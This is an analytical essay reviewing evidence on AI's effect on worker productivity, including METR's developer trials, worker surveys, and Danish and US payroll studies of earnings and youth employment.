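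Maier and colleagues found that the pooled effect stayed flat as they added studies year by year, and inferred that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The data give little support for this inference, because the team ordered the studies by publication date, not by the age of the model, and half of the 16 estimates come from tools based on GPT-3 or its close relatives. One would expect a flat effect if researchers kept publishing results about the same old tools.

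In the example above, coding filled 37% of the week. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the developer would complete 59% more tasks, compared with 26% more in the trials. A far better tool could therefore roughly double the measured gain, but to increase it tenfold, the tool would also have to take over some of the other 63%, such as testing, reviewing or deciding what to build. Agents have begun to do some of this work, which is the best reason to expect that the old trials now understate the effect.

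The delay affects negative results too. GPT-4, which failed on the consulting case, is a 2023 model, and a current one might well read the interview notes properly. Quoting the 19-point shortfall as a limit of AI is the same mistake as quoting 55.8% as its current benefit. The more durable finding is that the consultants did not know which tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. A better model doesn't necessarily make its mistakes easier to predict, since those that remain may be harder to spot.

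Short experiments can avoid this delay. Noy and Zhang ran theirs within three months of ChatGPT's release and published it the same year, which was possible because each participant worked for under an hour on tasks invented for the study. The Microsoft trial took six months and involved 66 firms. Evidence about the newest tools will therefore come mostly from short experiments, which tend to find the largest effects. More realistic trials will usually cover tools that people have stopped using by the time the results appear.

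## Programmers' estimates tested against the clock

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial in which AI slowed most of the programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up. In early 2025 METR timed experienced programmers on their own work and fixed the list of tasks before deciding which ones they could use AI for. The trial therefore did not rely on invented tasks, as laboratory trials do, or on counts of pull requests, as company trials do.

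### How the first trial worked

The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the participants had worked on them for five years. Each participant listed real bugs to fix and features to add, breaking up anything longer than about two hours, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI would be allowed on each task.

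On tasks where METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they had to work without generative AI. They earned $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance the AI tasks were slightly harder. The developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. METR corrected for this with the equation

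$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, $A$ is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation left over. The percentage change in time due to AI is $e^{\beta}-1$. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss could not have influenced them. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.17, which means 19% more time with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Simply comparing the average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

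### What people expected and what they felt

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They knew the study's design, the projects and how much experience the developers had with AI tools, and METR offered them up to $50 or $100 for accurate predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64× |
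| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61× |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32× |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25× |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84× |

The developers barely changed their estimates after about 30 hours of work each. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they weren't bad at judging their work in general. They could also roughly rank tasks by how well AI suited them. On the third or so of tasks where they expected the largest savings, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. But they were much too optimistic about all of the tasks.

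Nobody has a good explanation for why the experience didn't correct them. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that this was a question "that our work does not fully speak to". My best guess is that people judge how long work took partly by how hard it felt.

Some developers told METR that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. Of all the developers, 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

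### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. They discarded recordings that were broken, showed cheating or differed from the reported times by more than 20%, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they spent more than the time they saved on writing prompts, reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output (9% of their time), waiting for it (4%) and doing nothing visible on the screen. One developer reported using Twitter while waiting.

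The developers could not use much of the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them often had to make major changes to the ones they did accept. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before discarding everything and solving it by hand.

METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The most interesting of the five is over-optimism about AI. The developers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so being allowed to use it shouldn't have slowed them down if they had judged it correctly. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

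The other four causes come from the setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd line of code has to stay for compatibility with older versions. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experts. On an unfamiliar task, one developer thought AI had saved three hours.

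It is less clear whether AI led programmers to do more work on each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when they could use AI, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. If some of the extra code was useful, the 19% figure overstates how much AI slowed them down. All these comparisons split a small set of tasks into even smaller groups, and METR presents them only as suggestive.

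### Objections to the slowdown

The developers reported their own times, which METR checked against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports. Hourly pay could have encouraged people to work slowly, but it applied to tasks with and without AI, so it would explain the result only if it slowed them more when they had AI. METR avoided bonuses for finished tasks because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces to earn more of them.

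The sample of 16 developers is small, but METR randomly assigned tasks rather than people, so the relevant sample for judging whether AI slowed these particular developers is the 246 tasks. Even so, the lower end of the interval is a slowdown of only 2%, and a method that also allowed for variation between developers gave a somewhat wider interval. The result may not apply to other programmers, because METR recruited through its own contacts, online communities and GitHub, and included only people who were willing and able to take part. About three-quarters of the participants were estimated to be slower with AI and a quarter faster.

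The programmer Simon Willison thought the trial mostly showed how long it takes to learn to work with AI. Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. METR saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use.

Only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. After METR published the paper, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours, correcting a lower earlier figure. Including that developer's tasks reduced the gain to roughly zero. The trial therefore gives decent evidence that a few dozen hours of practice did not help much, and almost none about very experienced users.

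The best reason not to apply the result widely is that the developers were working on mature codebases they knew well, and METR agrees. It wrote that the result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR never claimed that AI slows programmers down in general, though some people who quoted the 19% figure did. It also expected more reliable AI systems to help even these developers.

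### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It used the same method but covered a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time. The returning group's change from a slowdown to a speed-up is less certain than it looks, because the group included only the ten of the original 16 developers who were willing to come back, and the intervals from the two trials overlap slightly.

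METR (2026) concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing. Participants had to give up AI on about half of their tasks, and more developers than before refused, even for $50 an hour on work they chose themselves. Those who refused probably included the developers who gained the most from AI, which would make the measured gain too small.

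Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer had one such task and ten ordinary tasks that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 5%. AI would save 19 of the 40 hours, or nearly half. If the developer submitted only the ordinary tasks, the measured saving would be only 5%.

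The 20 hours was the developer's own guess, and the first trial showed how wrong such guesses can be. But it also showed that developers could tell which tasks AI suited best, so METR is probably right that AI would have helped more with the missing tasks than with the rest. METR has no similar evidence about the developers who stayed away.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Lower pay makes people more likely to refuse or hold back tasks, so it lowers the estimate too. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but because the pay changed at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the increase in refusals came from growing reliance on AI.

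Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is, so the estimated gain from AI is again too small.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took, because developers often worked on something else while the agent was running. For example, a developer might have three tasks that each take an hour by hand. With AI, each still takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer overlaps them and finishes all three in an hour and a half. Timing each task separately shows no gain, although the developer has worked twice as fast. Counting only the minutes spent typing prompts would overstate the gain, so the estimate can be too low or too high.

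Two other problems have an unclear effect on the measured gain. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, which could bias the result in either direction. Others had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit the AI, so the time saved may not match the value gained.

METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound, and called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much more AI was helping than a year earlier. The missing developers and tasks seemed to be a minority, which limits the bias, but they may matter most for judging what AI can do for its most enthusiastic users.

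### Looking for the missing gains

Using METR's published data, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the others. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved an estimated 25%.

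TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%. The calculation shows that selection could plausibly hide a gain several times larger than the measured one, but the 20% is not a corrected estimate. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not try to estimate the uncertainty. The missing tasks may also be unlike any in the data. If AI shortened a task from 20 hours to two, it would save 90% of the time, far more than TFD's best developer saved.

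### When few people will work without AI

METR's difficulty would arise with any tool that people come to depend on. Measuring the tool's effect requires some people to work without it, and the more useful people think it is, the fewer will agree. Those who still agree become less like the typical user. A comparison is therefore easiest to arrange when a tool is new and people have hardly learned to use it.

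The refusals show that programmers value AI, but they don't prove that it saves a lot of time. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed most of them down, so people may want to keep a tool because it makes work more pleasant.

The people who agree to work without AI also change. One developer in the second trial compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR's first paper had already raised the possibility that programmers' unaided skills would fade. If they do, a growing gap between working with and without AI would partly reflect people getting worse without it. The gap is still the right measure for a firm deciding whether to cancel its licences next month, but not for an economist who wants to know how much AI has added since programmers first had it.

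Bowley doubts that anyone can still design a practical controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers can pay people more and ask them to give up AI for less time. METR has considered both, along with assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, but even more of them would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Each option becomes harder as people rely more on AI.

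METR has therefore tried methods that do not need a comparison group working without AI. One of them used 5,305 records of work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff actually spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. The person with the highest speedup ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

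METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. People use Claude Code on tasks that suit it, and some of those tasks would never have been done by hand. For one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time. In the 34 cases METR could compare, the model also tended to give longer estimates than people did. Epoch AI's analysis of engineers' output also had no comparison without AI and relied on language models' estimates, and Epoch AI likewise called its result an upper bound on the time saved.

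Productivity gains can also be estimated from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The argument assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because code has grown much faster than finished software in Demirer's data.

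METR's assessment of Anthropic compares how fast the company's models improved with how fast they had improved earlier, instead of counting lines of code. It estimates that the pace was about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's staff already had AI tools in the earlier period, so this too compares more AI with less.

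The pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026 solves the problem of refusals most neatly. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold one back, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. The pilot's 1.8-fold speed-up only compares those two models. In principle, researchers could compare each model with its predecessor in the same way and multiply the gains to estimate the speed-up over working without AI. The errors would multiply too, and each comparison would hold only for its own task. The chain would also have to start with the step from no AI to an early tool, where programmers have ranged from 0.84 times their normal speed in METR's first trial to 2.26 times in the Copilot experiment.

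## Surveys of workers about their own gains

Surveys can include programmers who refuse to work without AI, because nobody has to give up a tool to say how much it helps. They are also cheap and can cover kinds of work that no trial has covered. The main reason to doubt the answers is METR's first trial, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Few other studies can check people's estimates against measured results, and not all of those that can find overestimates.

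### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR expected answers about speed to overstate how much more useful people's work had become, so it also asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median gains in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

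The questions about months and fractions should give matching answers, since someone who would have needed two months to do the work would have produced half as much in one. METR was surprised that the answers differed noticeably.

METR asked one version of the question about three dates. The median respondent remembered a value gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure fits what people reported at the time. But those reports include the incorrect estimates programmers gave in METR's first trial, so the agreement is little reason to trust the respondents' memories.

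METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier overestimates and corrected for them, in which case everyone else's answers are probably too high. The staff may also have overcorrected, or they may have fewer chances to switch to tasks that AI does well.

METR looked into the seven people who claimed a gain of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains, because their visible work wasn't enormously more valuable than before. Two others made claims about their agents that METR found hard to believe. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the last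 two. These were the seven most extreme answers, so the check doesn't show that smaller claims, such as a gain of 2 times, are also inflated.

The sample is not representative of programmers, let alone of workers in general. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR dropped ten responses for inconsistencies, and the threefold median speedup is sensitive to how strictly it screens for them.

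### Speed gain and value gain

A worker can correctly report a threefold speed gain and still produce much less than three times the value. This happens when AI makes a minor task so quick that people start doing it, or do much more of it.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on analysis, which AI does not speed up. AI cuts the time needed to build a small website from 120 hours to four, so the researcher now spends 36 hours a week on analysis and four on a website. This work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher never built websites when they took 120 hours each. If a website is worth as much as eight hours of analysis, the week's work is now worth 44 hours of analysis, only 1.1 times as much as before. METR (2026) calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

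Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, work out limits on the value of such a change. Suppose the time for a task falls from $t_0$ to $t_1$, and a person goes from doing it $x_0$ times to doing it $x_1$ times. The gain, measured in hours of other work, satisfies

$$(t_0-t_1)\,x_0 \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; (t_0-t_1)\,x_1$$

The researcher makes no websites without AI ($x_0 = 0$) and one a week with it ($x_1 = 1$), so the gain is between zero and 116 hours a week. The actual gain is four hours, because the researcher spends four hours on a website worth eight. If a survey measures only speed, all 116 hours count as a gain. These limits hold only if people divide their time in the best way and know how much AI speeds up each task, and METR's first trial gives reason to doubt that they know this.

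The measures differ less when AI speeds up work that people were already doing. In METR's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, and the engineer still splits the day equally. The old day's work, four of each, would now take six hours, a speed gain of 1.33 times. The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 1.5 times.

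METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41. The table adds a second case in which a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one.

| Example | Speed gain on the old mix of tasks | Value gain | Speed gain on the new mix of tasks |
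|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.5× |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3× |
| Website 30 times as fast | 1× | 1.1× | 3.9× |

When asked about speed, people probably think of the work they do now, which gives the figure in the last column. A lot of that work may be new. In an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff reported that they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work.

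METR expected a larger gap between speed and value than its survey found. Value is harder to think about, so some respondents may have answered the value questions with speed in mind. If so, the figure of 1.4 to 2 times for value is still too high.

### Time saved and output in South Korea

METR's respondents were mostly heavy users of the newest tools. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, by the Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh (2026), reports a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, weighted to match the working population. About 52% had used generative AI for work, and 37% had done so in the previous week. The recent users reported that AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, and around half reported almost no change.

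Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Workers who had saved a lot of time reported, on average, no larger increase in output than workers who had saved none.

Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure at work, based on the hours people reported rather than their explanations. Among users, breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, but this looks like less than half of the time saved. The paper gives respondents' reasons only for the 36.1% of users whose output had fallen, of whom 40.4% said they weren't yet used to the tools. That could explain why AI lowered some people's output, but not why others saved time without producing more.

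The answers about job satisfaction give some support to the leisure explanation. Among workers with the same change in output, those who had saved an extra 10% of their time reported a rise in satisfaction about 0.4 points larger, on a scale from −5 to 5.

The way the survey measured time may also have pushed the correlation towards zero. Suh and Oh asked how weekly hours on each task had changed. Someone who writes reports twice as fast with AI could write the same number in half the time, or twice as many in the same hours. Workers who made either choice would have gained from AI, but a group of them would show no positive correlation between time saved and extra output. Errors in people's guesses also weaken a correlation. The result is therefore good evidence that reported time savings are a poor guide to extra output, and much weaker evidence that AI left output unchanged.

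### Checking answers against records

Researchers rarely have both self-reports and activity records for the same people. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) notes that studies of code records usually include no self-reports, and that those combining long-run records with a survey ran the survey only once.

In *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025) compared 25 developers who adopted Copilot with 14 who did not at NAV IT, the technology division of a large public-sector organisation in Norway. The comparison covered the year before Copilot arrived and the year after. The adopters were already committing code more than twice as often as the others before they had Copilot. Afterwards they added about 200 lines a week, up from 188, a change small enough to be due to chance.

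In a spring 2024 survey, all 25 Copilot users at NAV IT reported that their productivity was unchanged or higher, including many whose activity had fallen. The correlation between the change they reported and the change in their weekly commits was 0.17. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. The commit records also covered only NAV IT's public projects.

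*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a large software company that gave some engineers their first access to Copilot for three weeks. Their average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 out of 5, though they didn't trust the tools any more than before. Butler and colleagues found no significant effect on the engineers' code changes, pull requests or coding time.

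But the trial could easily have missed a real gain. About a quarter of each group didn't follow the instructions, and excluding them left 35 people with new access and 29 without. Butler and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 6% chance of detecting an effect on code changes.

### When Copilot users guessed too low

The usual example of people underestimating AI comes from the first Copilot trial. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time but estimated their gain at 35% on average. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with METR's trial and suggests that AI can exceed expectations on small, well-defined tasks and disappoint on large projects that depend heavily on context.

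This may be true, but the original paper is weak evidence for it. The control group, who did not use Copilot in the trial and only watched a one-minute demonstration video, also estimated a gain of 35%. The users' estimate may therefore have come more from Copilot's reputation than from their experience of the task.

The two percentages also measure different things, productivity and time saved. A 35% rise in productivity means about 26% less time, so the underestimate could be larger than it looks. But the trial's estimate of time saved is imprecise enough that the true saving could be 26%, in which case the users guessed correctly.

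Using Copilot raised the highest monthly price people would consider paying for it, which averaged $27 among those who had used it and $17 among those who had only seen the video.

Several METR staff members estimated how much faster Claude Code had made their day's work, and all of their answers were lower than a language model's estimate from their session records. METR considers the model's estimate too high, so the staff may still have overestimated.

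### Why feelings and records disagree

To estimate a gain from AI, people have to compare a task they did with one they only imagine. They seem to judge the task they did reasonably well. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that programmers' ratings of their own performance and effort tracked their measured performance in the same way with AI as without it. The imagined task is much harder to judge, and watching a one-minute video apparently led people to the same guess as using AI.

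When people imagine working without AI, they probably think of the effort as well as the time. One NAV IT developer felt more productive because they less often struggled all day with something that might lead nowhere, and others found the work more fun. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 developers at SAP and found that how productive they felt depended on the quality of the AI's output. It cites *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), which found that the share of Copilot's suggestions people accepted tracked felt productivity more closely than the other usage measures it tested. A developer can accept many good suggestions and still take longer overall.

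Time spent checking and redoing the AI's work is also easy to forget, because it comes in small pieces. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of logs from 800 programmers, half of them AI users. The AI users wrote much more code, but they also deleted much more and switched between activities more often. In a separate survey, 62 programmers who used AI reported higher productivity and little change in anything else. These were different people from those in the logs, so the study can't show that anyone misjudged their own work.

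Social pressure is harder to measure, but some workplaces have given people reasons to sound enthusiastic about AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI, and that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 95% of practitioners reported a productivity gain, but the researchers warned that optimism and the wish to give an acceptable answer could have influenced the responses.

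Activity records have the opposite weakness, since they miss a lot of useful work. Agarwal and colleagues tracked 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer spent twice as much on coding agents, they made only about 10% more commits. But in a company survey, technical staff reported using agents for work other than writing code, such as analysis or planning, in 89% of their evaluations of an agent. Some of that work may have been valuable and some wasted, and the usage logs don't show which. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match the hours people reported saving with their commits.

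Records can also miss an improvement in the work itself. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) found that software teams completed 59.1% more "story points" after adopting AI, while the number of lines of code they committed did not change, and concluded that each line had become more valuable. But story points are scores that teams give their own tasks according to size, so the teams may instead have begun scoring more generously.

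Because of these gaps in the records, flat activity doesn't prove that workers imagined their gains. The gaps are a much weaker reason to believe gains of two or three times, because studies with enough data do find effects. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks and compared each person's weeks with one another. For the same amount of coding time, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. They chose when to use Copilot, and may have used it most when the work suited it, so the true effect could be smaller. A threefold gain across most of the job would be hard to miss in data like these.

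Some of the remaining difference between surveys and experiments may reflect real gains from newer tools. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more without supervision.

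## Evidence from companies and payroll records

If AI makes workers much more productive, their pay, their hours or the number of people their employers hire should eventually change. Payroll and tax records cover all three month by month, and nobody has to guess how a task would have gone without AI. But these records don't measure what people produce, which can increase while pay stays the same.

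### Pay and hours in Denmark

The Danish tax authorities record every employee's earnings, hours and occupation each month. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked these records to two surveys about chatbots. Statistics Denmark sent the surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, each to 115,000 workers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second one. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect first, including software development, teaching, accounting, journalism and office work.

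The two economists compared how pay had changed for chatbot users and for non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{users after} - \text{users before}) - (\text{non-users after} - \text{non-users before})$$

The "before" period ends in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. Users already had this advantage before ChatGPT existed, so comparing changes in earnings matters. Someone looking only at data from 2024 could easily have credited the chatbots for the difference.

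The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily chatbot users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect on earnings, though those estimates are much less precise. Among users, 97.7% also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

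*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the first version of the study, ruled out effects above 1% and reported an average time saving of 3%. The newer analysis would still have detected the effect if employers had passed on the whole 3% as higher pay, but it might have missed it if they had passed on only a third. The study therefore rules out full payment for the time saved, but not payment for a small share of it.

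The study can't show whether users produced more after ChatGPT's release, because the company accounts available to the researchers ended in 2022. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% reported extra breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh, by contrast, concluded that Korean workers took most of their gain as leisure. The 10% figure may be too low, since people may be reluctant to report longer breaks in a survey.

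Comparing users with non-users also misses effects that both groups share. If chatbots lowered pay across a whole occupation, the difference between the two groups could still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects are small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at 20%. The more serious limit is that the data end in December 2024, before most people had used agents.

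Chatbot users did switch occupations more often than non-users. As a result, by the end of 2024 they had shifted about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users into their current occupation. The switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people who have just started a new job may also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. The 12 points don't measure what AI added to their pay, because most of the comparison group did not change occupation, and changing jobs often brings a raise.

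### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that people have already lost jobs because of AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into fifths.

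Employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, so there was no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Firms hired fewer of these workers but did not dismiss more. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

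Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing them with the current one exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that the decline in these jobs began too early for AI to be the main cause. They used unemployment insurance claims to estimate unemployment risk for each occupational group. In exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that 2021 and 2022 graduates were already getting fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier graduates had.

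Several other possible causes date from around the time of ChatGPT's release. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology firms ended their pandemic hiring spree, and a tax change made software developers' salaries more expensive to deduct. When Frank and colleagues allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research also found the timing somewhat surprising, given how little AI models could do in 2022.

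Three members of Frank's team are affiliated with the same Stanford lab as Brynjolfsson. Frank is also affiliated with an institute at Microsoft, which has an interest in AI not being to blame. The teams agree on more than the headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal, and they report the main weaknesses themselves, which are that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

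Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. This could mean that the market for new graduates is weak for reasons unrelated to AI. But models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment might also remove part of AI's real effect. More data on the same occupations would not show which explanation is right.

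The unemployment records are weaker evidence against the payroll finding than they first seem. People who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so the records can miss the reduced hiring that the payroll data show. The records also end in October 2025, and the LinkedIn data on job starts end in December 2024, but the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026. Interest rates had peaked long before then, so high rates probably don't explain the whole gap.

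The two explanations predict different things in at least four comparisons:

| Comparison | If AI is the main cause | If other forces are | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI and similar firms that don't | Adopters cut junior jobs more | Both cut equally | No difference in Denmark; a larger fall at US firms advertising generative AI roles |
| Junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations | Junior jobs fall more | Both weaken | Only junior jobs fall in ADP's data; both fall in US job advertisements |
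| Before and after interest rates peaked | Gap keeps widening | Gap stops or closes | Still widening in June 2026 |
| Jobs where people use AI to replace tasks and jobs where they use it as a helper | Only the first kind shrinks | No difference | The first kind shrinks for young workers |

The comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not is the most useful, because it uses what firms did with AI instead of guesses about which occupations it might affect. Denmark also saw a decline in early-career jobs in several exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of early-career workers more than others did, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an extra reduction of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a national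 decline of about 0.6.

Frank and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum. In that study, junior employment at firms that advertised jobs for generative AI specialists fell relative to other firms from 2023 onwards. However, junior employment overall had already stopped growing by mid-2022, and firms that hire AI specialists may differ from their competitors in many other ways.

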